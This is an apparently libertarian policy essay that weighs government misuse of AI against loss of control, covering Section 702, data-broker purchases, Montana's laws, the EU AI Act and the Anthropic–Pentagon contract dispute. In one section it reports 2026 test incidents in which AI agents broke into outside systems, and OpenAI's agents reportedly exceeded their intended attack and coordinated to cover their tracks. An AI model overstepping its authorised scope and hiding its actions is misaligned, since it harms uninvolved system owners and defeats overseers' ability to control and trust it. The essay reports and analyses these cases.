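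Sacks and the investment firm Craft Ventures also kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Eight members of Congress complained in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2025) that he was still a general partner at the firm while working for the White House. The White House had given him ethics waivers, which Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called a sham. Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of holdings, that the job had cost him money, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. He also helped shape the executive order against state AI laws that Trump signed in December 2025. Andreessen Horowitz, which hosted him on the podcast, had lobbied for the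 order.

None of this makes his argument wrong, but it is a reason to notice which remedy he chose. Lighter rules for developers would help the companies he had invested in, while limits on what agencies can buy would take customers away from some AI companies. Reuters reported that Sacks gave up the White House post in March 2026 to co-chair the president's council of science and technology advisers.

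### Wayne Crews and the entanglement of government with industry

Clyde Wayne Crews Jr. studies regulation at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He calls the danger "misalignment by design". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. In the institute's *Welcome to the Machine*, Crews says the more serious misalignment is political and comes from the deliberate entanglement of government with private companies. "The greatest AI threat isn't technological, it's political," he said in the announcement of his report, *AI Industrial Policy Schemes Create “Misalignment by Design”*.

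Crews worries about a government that is a company's partner, funder, regulator and customer at once. A company that depends on federal contracts and subsidies has reasons to do what officials ask even when no law requires it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's two-part essay *Misalignment by design* uses the term "regulatory dark matter" for subsidies, guidance and purchasing rules that steer companies but don't appear in official counts of regulations. It blames both Democrats and Republicans, starting with the Obama administration's 2016 AI strategy.

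Crews spends a large part of the report attacking OpenAI's proposals for a public wealth fund and larger unemployment benefits, which he thinks would make people dependent on the state. A reader could accept everything he says about surveillance and still see no threat to liberty in a wealth fund.

Crews would ban the use of AI in warrantless surveillance sweeps, make agencies cut back their own AI systems and end federal subsidies for favoured technologies. The institute also says that Washington should generally not regulate AI companies, and that private harms should be dealt with through liability, contracts, insurance and property rights.

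This programme has two weak points. It relies on proper liability rules for harmful new technologies, but the institute itself concedes that Americans have arguably neglected to develop them. The institute's two publications are also in tension, since the report recommends overriding excessive regulation by the states, while the essay praises "competitive federalism", in which states try out different rules.

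Crews holds no government office. He writes *Ten Thousand Commandments*, an annual survey of the federal regulatory state, and he argued against regulators long before chatbots existed, so his conclusion about AI companies is predictable. It is more surprising that he demands agencies give up their own AI systems, since industry lobbyists seldom ask the government to buy less.

### Why the same fear leads to different remedies

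Whitehead, Sacks and Crews fear similar harm from the state, but they disagree about how it gets its new power. Whitehead worries about agencies using AI, and the remedy for that is to restrict the agencies. Sacks warned about the government supervising the companies that make AI, which would be remedied by keeping regulators away from them. Crews worries about both the use and the supervision.

There is plenty of evidence that agencies gain power by using AI, from plate readers to face recognition. There was much less evidence that they gain power by supervising it when Sacks spoke, because no American official had the power to approve or reject an AI model before release. His best example was a rule from the last week of the Biden administration that would have required licences for most sales of advanced AI chips. The Trump administration rescinded it.

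People who blame the technology industry rather than the state favor different remedies. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, shares many of Sacks's political allies but distrusts the industry. He told NPR that opening a nail salon on Capitol Hill involves ten times more regulation than AI does, and he wants companies to pause their pursuit of superintelligence until people understand the risks better.

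### What the ranking requires

The rival fear has a name among AI researchers. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, in ways those people cannot readily stop. Whether state misuse is worse than loss of control, or than private misuse such as criminals attacking computers with AI, depends on four things:

1. Likelihood: how probable it is that governments will do serious harm with AI, compared with criminals, companies or uncontrolled systems.
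2. Severity: how many people each danger would hurt, and how badly.
3. Reversibility: whether people could recover afterwards.
4. Separateness: whether the dangers are distinct enough to rank at all, or whether the same events and the same safeguards belong to several of them.

State misuse is clearly the more likely danger. Petti doesn't have to forecast anything, because governments already use AI to choose targets and have a long record of abusing whatever tools they had.

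The more likely danger isn't necessarily the greater one, however. Suppose it were certain that governments would use AI to kill a million people over the next twenty years, and that a complete loss of control would kill a billion. Loss of control would then carry the same expected harm at a probability of one in a thousand, and ten times as much at 1 percent. These numbers are invented, and they favour loss of control by comparing its worst case with an ordinary case of state abuse. The worst case of state abuse, a permanent dictatorship over billions of people, could reverse the order again. The ranking therefore depends on small probabilities that nobody has measured, and Sacks said "by far" without estimating any of them.

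Reversibility doesn't show whether the state is the main AI danger either. People have often recovered from tyranny, as East Germans did in 1989. Those recoveries depended partly on soldiers and officials who stopped obeying, and AI could make such people unnecessary. Small failures to control AI are reversible too, since engineers can shut a system down. But people would have no obvious way to recover from a dictatorship with automated police or an AI system that nobody can stop.

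### The 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside computer systems during tests. Senator Bernie Sanders responded by calling for a pause in AI development. In a Cato Institute post, *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, Juan Londoño (2026) rejects the pause but distinguishes between the cases. Testers had accidentally left Anthropic's and Meta's models connected to the internet, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Londoño finds the OpenAI case more worrying because the model carried out a more complex attack than its testers seem to have intended, using weaknesses they had thought were out of its reach. Petti adds that OpenAI's agents coordinated to cover their tracks.

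Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person and obscures the important questions. The definition of loss of control avoids this problem because it refers only to what the responsible people intended and whether they could stop the system. OpenAI's agents did things their testers had not intended, but the company contained them, so this was not a case of a system that people can't readily stop.

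The incidents undermine one of the premises behind Sacks's ranking. *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes an August 2025 post in which he declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" and said that AI models were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives. He repeated the point in the November interview. But OpenAI's agents pursued a task that their testers had given them, by means that nobody had approved. Even if Sacks is right that AI only does what people ask of it, people could still lose control of how it does it.

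He also found competition reassuring, because several companies had models of similar strength and none was far ahead. This is a good answer to the fear that one AI system will dominate all the others, but a poor answer to the fear that some system will escape control, since having more companies with powerful agents creates more places where a test can go wrong.

After the incidents, Sacks said that developers are responsible for making their technology safe. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reported that he also asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down. That's a fair question, since a company that believes its product is dangerous can stop making it. But Sacks had described AI companies as constantly leapfrogging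 each other, and a company that stops alone in such a race mostly loses its place to a rival.

Petti responded to the incidents by saying that the danger "isn't in the nature of AI itself". He is right that people set up the faulty tests, and his list of deaths is strong evidence that state misuse has been the worse danger so far. But it is not evidence of which danger will be worse once the systems are more capable, and people who worry about loss of control are mostly talking about those later systems.

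Londoño, who dislikes regulation, accepts more of the worry. He writes that potential loss of control "should be taken seriously, especially at the testing stages". He wants companies to use the incidents to build better test environments, but he opposes a pause because he thinks it would let attackers catch up with those defending computer systems. He also blames the Anthropic and Meta incidents on human error. That explanation is less reassuring than it sounds, especially to libertarians, because engineers make mistakes just as officials do, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute warns that officials will use AI to spread theirs more widely than ever before. The owners of the outside systems had not agreed to the tests, so even Nozick's minimal state might have grounds to restrict such tests.

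### Dangers that overlap

The ranking also treats the dangers as separate, though some of Petti's own examples suggest that they overlap. He cites a security report in which Anthropic said that the Iranian military and its allies in Yemen had used the company's model Claude to gather intelligence and develop software for guiding weapons. That is state misuse, but no limit on American agencies could have prevented it. The developer is much better placed to notice and block such a customer, so requiring developers to watch for dangerous uses would address both state and private misuse. Many libertarians would dislike such a rule because it would make companies monitor their customers.

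A government can also misuse AI and lose control of it at the same time, for example if an autonomous drone loses contact with its pilot and attacks the wrong people. An agency that hands its work to AI agents takes on whatever faults the agents have.

Private misuse is also hard to separate from state misuse. Londoño points out that attackers with weaker models can compensate with more labour. As AI gets cheaper, they will need less labour, just as police will. Criminals can't tax or imprison anyone, but a court order can't stop a criminal group the way it can stop a police department.

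### From the ranking to the rules

Suppose that state misuse really is the greatest danger. It still doesn't follow that frontier-model safety rules are unnecessary. Heart disease kills far more Americans than house fires do, and nobody concludes that electrical wiring needs no standards. To get from "the state is a grave danger" to "there should be no frontier rules", a speaker needs at least one further premise:

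- The other dangers are too small to justify any rule.
- Private remedies, such as lawsuits, insurance and the developers' own caution, will deal with them.
- The rules would add more to the danger from the state than they would take away from the others.

Sacks relied on the first of these in 2025, and the incidents of 2026 have made it harder to defend. The institute relies heavily on private remedies. Courts can make a company pay for computers it has damaged, but they can't collect more than the company is worth or undo a disaster.

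The third premise is the most serious, and both Sacks and Crews use it. Sacks says that reporting requirements are a stepping stone to pre-release approval. His evidence is a lawyer's account of an answer that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave to an audience. Even if the account is accurate, it shows what one company wants, and legislators would still have to vote for such a requirement. Crews would say that the government gains influence through standards boards and federally backed test centres well before it has the power to approve releases.

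Fear of the state is a strong argument against licensing, because officials who can withhold permission to release a model have something to bargain with, and a company that needs their approval may hesitate to refuse them a favour. It is a weak argument against disclosure rules, such as a requirement to publish safety plans, since officials who read the plans learn only what everyone else can.

The case for restricting the agencies themselves requires none of these premises. Crews opposes nearly all federal rules for AI companies, and Whitehead complains that the companies have too few guardrails, but both want the law to limit what the government can do with AI surveillance.

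## Laws that limit what the state may do with AI

Crews and Whitehead agree on little except that the law should limit what agencies do with AI. Jennifer Huddleston, who studies technology policy at the Cato Institute, drew up a list of such limits in April 2026, while Anthropic and the Pentagon were fighting over military use of the company's models. In *The AI Policy Questions in the Underlying Issues of the Anthropic-Pentagon Case* (2026), she proposes four steps:

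1. Set clear rules on what the government may use its data for, and how.
2. Close the loopholes that let agencies buy bulk data from data brokers.
3. Reform programmes such as Section 702 that agencies could abuse or expand to spy on people at home.
4. Require approval, such as a subpoena or a warrant, before police and other agencies use certain technologies.

Huddleston points out that none of these steps restricts the development of AI. They aren't specific to AI either, so a ban on buying location data would apply to an agency whether it used a clerk or a language model to read the data.

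Her first step matters because agencies already hold a great deal of data that people had to give them. She cites a 2002 law that bars agencies from disclosing data they collected for statistics in a form that identifies someone, unless that person consents. She wants similar rules to stop one agency from using another's data for an unrelated purpose. The Privacy Act of 1974 already restricts sharing between agencies, but it exempts any "routine use" that an agency has announced in advance, and agencies write those announcements themselves.

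### Section 702 and searches for Americans

Section 702 lets intelligence agencies order American communications companies to hand over the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which normally hears only the government's side, approves categories of collection, such as counterterrorism, for up to a year at a time, but no judge approves the individual targets. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community.

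When an American writes to one of these targets, the agencies collect the message too and can keep it for up to five years. Officials can then search the database for the American's name or email address and read the results without a warrant. Critics call this a backdoor search, because officials would normally need a warrant to get the same messages from the email company. Representative Zoe Lofgren's office, in *The Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), says officials have used such searches to look into protesters, campaign donors, elected officials and a state judge who had complained to the FBI about police abuses.

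Congress tightened the rules in 2024 by banning FBI searches whose only purpose was to find evidence of a crime, with a few exceptions. The Foundation for American Innovation argues in *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026) that the ban had little effect because officials can usually say that a search also has a foreign intelligence purpose. However, the FBI's reported searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Lawfare, a national security law site, reports that the surveillance court found the bureau's compliance improving.

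These figures weaken the claim that the FBI routinely rummages through Americans' messages. They also weaken the other side's claim that judges couldn't handle the work if every search needed a warrant, since the bureau now makes about 20 searches a day, down from 327. AI could push the number up again, because an agent can run searches all day at almost no cost.

The Government Surveillance Reform Act, a bipartisan bill that senators introduced on 12 March 2026, would renew Section 702 until April 2030 and add a warrant requirement. Officials could still search the database for an American and see whether it held anything, but they would need a warrant or an order from the surveillance court to read the messages, according to a summary by Senator Mike Lee's office, *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026). The bill makes exceptions for imminent threats to life, for people who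 consent, and for defence against cyberattacks. The warrant requirement does not cover metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when, which software has been able to analyse easily for decades.

The *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require a record of every search and every reading of an American's messages, with a date, a justification and an employee's name. If software did the searching, the record would name the employee who set it off. But the bill defines a query by the use of "1 or more terms" to retrieve information, so an agency might argue that a model reading the whole database, without a name to look for, isn't making a query. A judge could decide that the model's instructions count as terms, but it would be safer for Congress to settle the point first.

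Opponents of the warrant rule say it would slow investigations. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, but that figure covers the whole programme, and the rule would affect only searches for people who are American or in the United States. In 2023 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the programme's main watchdog, found that agencies had not shown that these searches had "nearly as significant value" as the programme overall. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) that officials with good reason to suspect an American could probably get a warrant anyway. But investigators often search early on to find out whether there is any reason for suspicion. A warrant rule would therefore lose some leads, as the requirement for warrants to search houses does.

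The courts disagree about whether the Constitution already requires a warrant. A federal appeals court held in 2019 that searching the database is a separate Fourth Amendment event from collecting the messages. After the case returned to the district court, the judge ruled in December 2024 that searching it for an American's messages requires a warrant or a recognised exception. The surveillance court, which supervises the programme, has rejected that view, as Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* notes.

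### The lapse in June 2026

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 because Congress had not renewed it. Collection continued because orders issued before the expiry stay in force until they run out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). In March, the surveillance court reportedly approved another year of collection. Its order is still secret, but the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Companies that refuse to cooperate risk a fine of $250,000 a day, according to Michigan Public (2026).

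If Congress does nothing before then, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The government has gone through that process for few of its current targets.

In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to act before the new Congress arrived in January because otherwise "it's going to be a very different 702" (quoted in Baratta 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than 25 other civil society groups oppose the plan and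 want Congress to debate the law separately and add a warrant rule. As of 18 November, negotiators hadn't decided whether the defence bill would include the renewal.

An expiry date on a surveillance power is a useful limit on the state because supporters must win a new vote to keep the power. It works less well when they can attach the renewal to a bill that legislators feel they must pass for other reasons.

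### Buying data

The data-broker loophole affects almost anyone with a phone, while Section 702 matters only to Americans who communicate with foreign targets. Apps collect location and browsing data and pass it to brokers, and agencies can buy it like any other customer. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, confirmed in March 2026 that the bureau buys Americans' data. Engadget's *Don't be surprised that the FBI is buying your location data* lists the Internal Revenue Service, the Secret Service, the border agency and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, among the buyers of location data.

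The legal argument for letting agencies buy location records is that the Fourth Amendment restrains the state only when it uses its power, and an agency buying data on the open market isn't doing so. Aaron Sobel sets out this argument in *End-Running Warrants*, a note in a Yale law journal. He thinks people reasonably expect their location records to be private, but concludes that the Constitution doesn't prevent agencies from buying them, and urges legislators to close the loophole.

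The Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie* that police carry out a search when they obtain phone location history, but the police in that case had compelled Google to produce the records. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* (2026) points out that neither *Chatrie* nor *Carpenter* decided whether an agency may buy similar records from a broker.

Jake Laperruque and Katelyn Ringrose argue in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (2026) that payment shouldn't make a difference. If phone users don't really share their location with Google, they share it even less with a broker that got it from a flashlight app. But Laperruque and Ringrose don't expect judges to close the loophole soon. Agencies buy data secretly, so few people know they have anything to challenge, and cases can take years. *Chatrie* began with a warrant issued seven years before the ruling.

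It is also unclear how far the ruling applies beyond phones. The Court distinguished a 1983 case in which police used a radio beeper to follow a car, partly because the car stayed on public roads. Police could use the same distinction to defend Flock's plate readers, which photograph cars only where anyone can see them. Laperruque and Ringrose think the distinction would make little sense, since it would let police track everyone entering or leaving a church but not people inside it. Courts will also have to decide whether police can get a warrant for the names of everyone who typed a particular question into a chatbot.

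Even where police need a warrant, the requirement may not stop many searches. Jason Hong, a computer scientist quoted in Macdonald's *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* (2026), calls the standard for getting one "a pretty low bar" because judges approve the overwhelming majority of applications. The requirement probably prevents more searches than the approval rate suggests, since police have a reason not to apply when they know they have no evidence. A warrant also has to describe what officers may search, so it is a poor tool for watching a whole population.

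Although libertarians usually defend voluntary exchange, they have reasons to support a ban on government agencies buying data about people's movements from brokers. The broker and the agency both agree to the sale, but the people in the data typically don't know about it. The agency pays with taxes and can use the data to arrest the people it tracks. A ban would also leave brokers free to sell to anyone else, and legislators control how the agency spends its money.

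The Government Surveillance Reform Act would impose such a ban on federal law enforcement, with six exceptions. Some are harmless, such as background checks to which the person has consented. Two could let a lot of data through:

- An agency could buy a large dataset containing Americans' data if it couldn't reasonably remove them first, as long as it followed procedures to exclude them. The attorney general, who oversees the FBI, would write the procedures.
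- An agency could buy information taken entirely from lawful public sources, except biometric data such as face images. Every company that had handled the data would have to swear that it had obtained them legally.

State and local police could keep buying data. At most, the bill would make them report each year how much they spent, what kinds of data they bought and roughly how many people the data covered.

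### Chatbot logs and voluntary disclosure

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and political opinions, and the company running the chatbot often keeps a record. The bill would require federal law enforcement to get a warrant before compelling a company to hand over chatbot logs, search histories or browsing records. Agencies would also need a warrant for location data however they got it, even if a company offered it for free.

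That leaves a gap for everything except location. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, notes that a company could still voluntarily give an agency its users' chatbot logs without a warrant. It suggests that Congress at least require companies to get users' informed consent through something more conspicuous than a clause in the terms of service. The bill does include a section on minimisation standards for voluntary disclosures. In surveillance law, such standards usually limit how officials keep, use and share information once they have it. Existing federal law lets customers sue communications companies that improperly disclose their records, although chatbot companies could dispute whether the law covers them.

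A company might volunteer logs because it believes a user is dangerous or because it wants a federal contract. Crews's worry about companies that depend on the government applies here, since an official who can't demand the logs can still ask for them. In *Chatrie*, Google made the police narrow their request, but a company with more to gain from the government's goodwill might not have done so.

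Closing the gap completely, with a flat ban on voluntary disclosure, would prevent an AI developer from reporting a user it noticed trying to make a biological weapon. The developer would have to wait for a warrant from officials who did not know the user existed. An emergency exception would solve most of this problem if it covered threats of large-scale harm that were not yet imminent.

### Requiring Congress to approve government AI

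Rules about data don't control what an agency does with AI once it has lawfully obtained the data. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress ban certain government uses of AI by default and vote on each exception. The ban could include uses in criminal investigation, prosecution, domestic intelligence and the deployment of troops at home.

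To get an exception, the president would send Congress a description of the system, its test results, its safeguards and the people who could use it. Congress would negotiate changes and pass an ordinary law approving only that system. Officials who knowingly used an unapproved system, and companies that knowingly helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. The proposal is modeled on the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. The essay argues that if a few AI systems come to do the work of whole departments, their design will matter at least as much as the choice of a department head.

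Its main example is a system that combines purchased data, camera footage, intelligence and mortgage applications, looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. Such a system would probably find thousands of real offences, and a government could use it against its opponents and ignore its friends. It might not break any data rule, and judges might approve every warrant. Defendants can rarely prove that prosecutors singled them out.

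Congress often fails to act, and the essay concedes that legislators may lack the expertise to judge AI systems or may hold up useful ones. It therefore proposes a new congressional office with its own technical staff, divided between the parties. Libertarians may see the risk of delay as an advantage. Under most surveillance laws, agencies can adopt new tools if Congress does nothing, but under the essay's proposal the ban would stay in place. Government AI would need something very close to pre-release approval, but officials, rather than private developers, would have to seek it.

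The proposal has weaknesses that public choice theory would predict. Companies selling AI systems would lobby for approval, and party leaders could slip it into the defence bill, as supporters of Section 702 hope to do. The proposal would also approve some kinds of AI in advance, possibly including "narrow" systems built for a single task, because they are less likely to replace large numbers of civil servants. Plate readers and face recognition might well qualify for advance approval, and they account for most of the documented abuse so far.

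### Montana's three laws

Montana went further than Congress in 2025, when its legislature passed three laws that together come close to what many libertarians want:

- **Senate Bill 282** stops state and local agencies from buying sensitive personal data, including precise location, that they would otherwise need a court's permission to demand. Montana was the first state to close the data-broker loophole in this way.
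- **House Bill 178** forbids state and local government to use AI to manipulate people's behaviour, to classify people in ways that lead to unlawful discrimination, or to watch public spaces, with exceptions such as finding missing people. A human official must review AI decisions that affect a person's rights.
- **Senate Bill 212**, the Right to Compute Act, protects private computing. Government restrictions on owning or using computers for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest.

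The Right to Compute Act allows some safety rules, and itself requires operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI to write a risk management policy. A duty on developers to publish their safety plans would probably pass the Act's test, since it hardly restricts anyone's use of a computer. A licence requirement for training large models would be much harder to justify, because the state would have to show that no narrower rule would work.

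These laws bind only Montana's own government, not the FBI or immigration agents working in the state. Federal law would override the Right to Compute Act where the two conflict, and a later legislature could repeal any of these laws by an ordinary vote. Still, they show that legislators can restrict government AI without creating an agency to supervise private developers.

### The European Union's combined approach

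The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, restricts both police and companies. It bans AI that scores people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based only on a profile of them, and the mass scraping of face images from the internet or security cameras. These bans took effect in February 2025.

Police may not use live face recognition in public places except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must first pass its own law allowing such uses, and a judge or independent authority must approve each one. In an emergency, police can start at once but must request approval within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the results.

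The Act sets weaker rules for police use of face recognition on recorded footage, and those rules have not yet taken effect. It also exempts systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an intelligence service can do things that the Act forbids the police to do. The exemption applies whether a public agency or a private contractor operates the system.

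Enforcement is uneven too. A company that breaks one of the bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides whether and how much its public authorities can be fined.

The same Act gives the European Commission power over developers of general-purpose AI models. Its AI Office can demand documents, test models and, if a developer doesn't fix a serious risk, restrict a model or have it taken off the market. In Europe, a libertarian can't have the Act's limits on police without also accepting this regulator. American legislators don't face that trade-off, because Montana's laws and the Government Surveillance Reform Act rely mainly on judges, logs and lawsuits to control officials.

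### Loss of control, private misuse and secret programmes

None of the American limits would have prevented the incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, because private companies were running the tests. Prior approval by Congress would address loss of control only inside the government, where legislators could see the test results and refuse a system that evaded its instructions. The logs in the Government Surveillance Reform Act might also help a little, since an employee whose name appears beside every search an agent makes has a reason to monitor it.

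Limits on the state don't stop private misuse either. A ban on government purchases would leave brokers free to sell the same location data to everyone else. Engadget reports that anti-abortion groups used such data to target people who had visited Planned Parenthood clinics. A general privacy law could stop sales to both government and private buyers, but many libertarians who would support restricting the FBI would oppose it because it would regulate private trade.

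Secret programmes are the hardest problem, because in them the state itself commits the misconduct these laws should prevent. Jeramie Scott of the privacy group EPIC notes in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (2026) that Congress banned the bulk collection of Americans' data under surveillance law in 2015. Agencies have since been able to buy data in bulk from brokers. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board might once have reported on such workarounds, but Americans for Responsible Innovation says the board has been "gutted" and can no longer issue critical reports.

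Part of the Government Surveillance Reform Act is meant to make secret violations easier to discover. Independent lawyers who advise the surveillance court would get access to its classified rulings. Officials would have 180 days to review important rulings for publication. People with reasonable grounds to think the government had spied on them could sue without first proving it. Prosecutors would have to tell defendants when evidence came from foreign intelligence surveillance, even if investigators had later obtained the same evidence another way.

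A president might also try to act without Congress. Six days before Section 702 lapsed, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chair the Intelligence and Judiciary committees, urged the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. The Government Surveillance Reform Act would make federal surveillance statutes the only legal basis for intercepting communications inside the United States. A president could dispute that provision by claiming a constitutional power to collect foreign intelligence, and the public might not learn of the dispute for years.

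## The Anthropic and Pentagon dispute over surveillance and weapons

While Congress argued about limits on government surveillance, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, tried to impose limits by contract. It refused to let the Pentagon use the models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. The Pentagon then declared the company a national security risk under two laws. By the autumn of 2026, one federal court had struck down the first declaration and another had upheld the second.

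### The contract terms

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out many undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic relaxed its usual rules so they could analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but it kept its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. With those prohibitions in place, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

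The prohibitions were only written promises. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used its models and had no technical way to enforce the terms.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions on the use of Claude with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered similar wording for all the department's AI contracts in January 2026. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that "existing law was not written to address".

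The Pentagon's spokesman said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The two sides still had a real disagreement, because "all lawful uses" includes running a model over location records bought through the data-broker loophole. The law allows this, and Anthropic's clause mattered most where Congress had not acted.

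At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable and gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. Otherwise, he said, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to have and too important to do without.

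Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) stressed that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. Fortune (2026) reported that the company said the Pentagon's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on surveillance or weapons.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during a six-month phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Agencies outside the dispute, including the Treasury and the federal housing finance regulator, dropped Claude within days. More than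 a hundred worried business customers contacted Anthropic, and the company estimated that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic had to sue twice because Hegseth had used two procurement laws, and challenges under the newer one must go straight to an appeals court, the D.C. Circuit. Congress wrote both laws to keep compromised technology out of government systems.

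| | Law of 2010 (section 3252) | Law of 2018 (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | 26 March 2026: judge blocks the designation | 8 April 2026: judges refuse to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by 2 to 1 |

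In April a D.C. Circuit panel decided that judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war would be worse than financial harm to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary and docket, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. One of the judges, Karen LeCraft Henderson, later called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach" at oral argument, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

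### The government's case

The government's best argument is that the elected president and Congress should decide how the military uses AI, rather than Amodei, whom nobody elected. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary who ran the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a prohibition. A commander who needs a supplier's permission during an attack has a serious problem, even if the supplier has good principles.

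Libertarians have reasons to take the government's position seriously. They want armed force to be subject to law, and a company's usage policy isn't law. They also believe in freedom of contract, which lets a buyer walk away from terms it dislikes. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, filed the only outside brief on the government's side. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a vendor that takes on work the military depends on and then reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

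The security argument is that Anthropic can change how Claude behaves. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that restrictions the company builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the raid, and Michael wrote that this made him doubt whether the company would keep its software running.

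Anthropic answered that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company still shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old models indefinitely. It also held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive, so Anthropic's "noble intentions", which the judges had no reason to doubt, were irrelevant.

Judge Lin had considered the same events much less significant. The refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that he had no objection to Claude's use in the disputed operation. The Pentagon tests every new model before approving it, and its officials never explained why testing wouldn't reveal a problem.

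Testing is a good safeguard against a model that openly refuses tasks, but it is less reliable against one that behaves normally until a rare situation arises, so the worry about hidden changes is reasonable. However, the government conceded to Judge Lin that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so the same worry would apply to whichever company replaced Anthropic. Anthropic differed only in that officials said they didn't trust it.

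If every AI supplier can alter its next model, and the law covers any alteration that might deny the Pentagon a function, a secretary could designate almost any supplier. In her dissent, Henderson argued that "manipulate" covers only deceptive, subversive acts, because Congress listed it alongside words such as "sabotage". She likewise warned that, on the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

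### Speech, notice and contract

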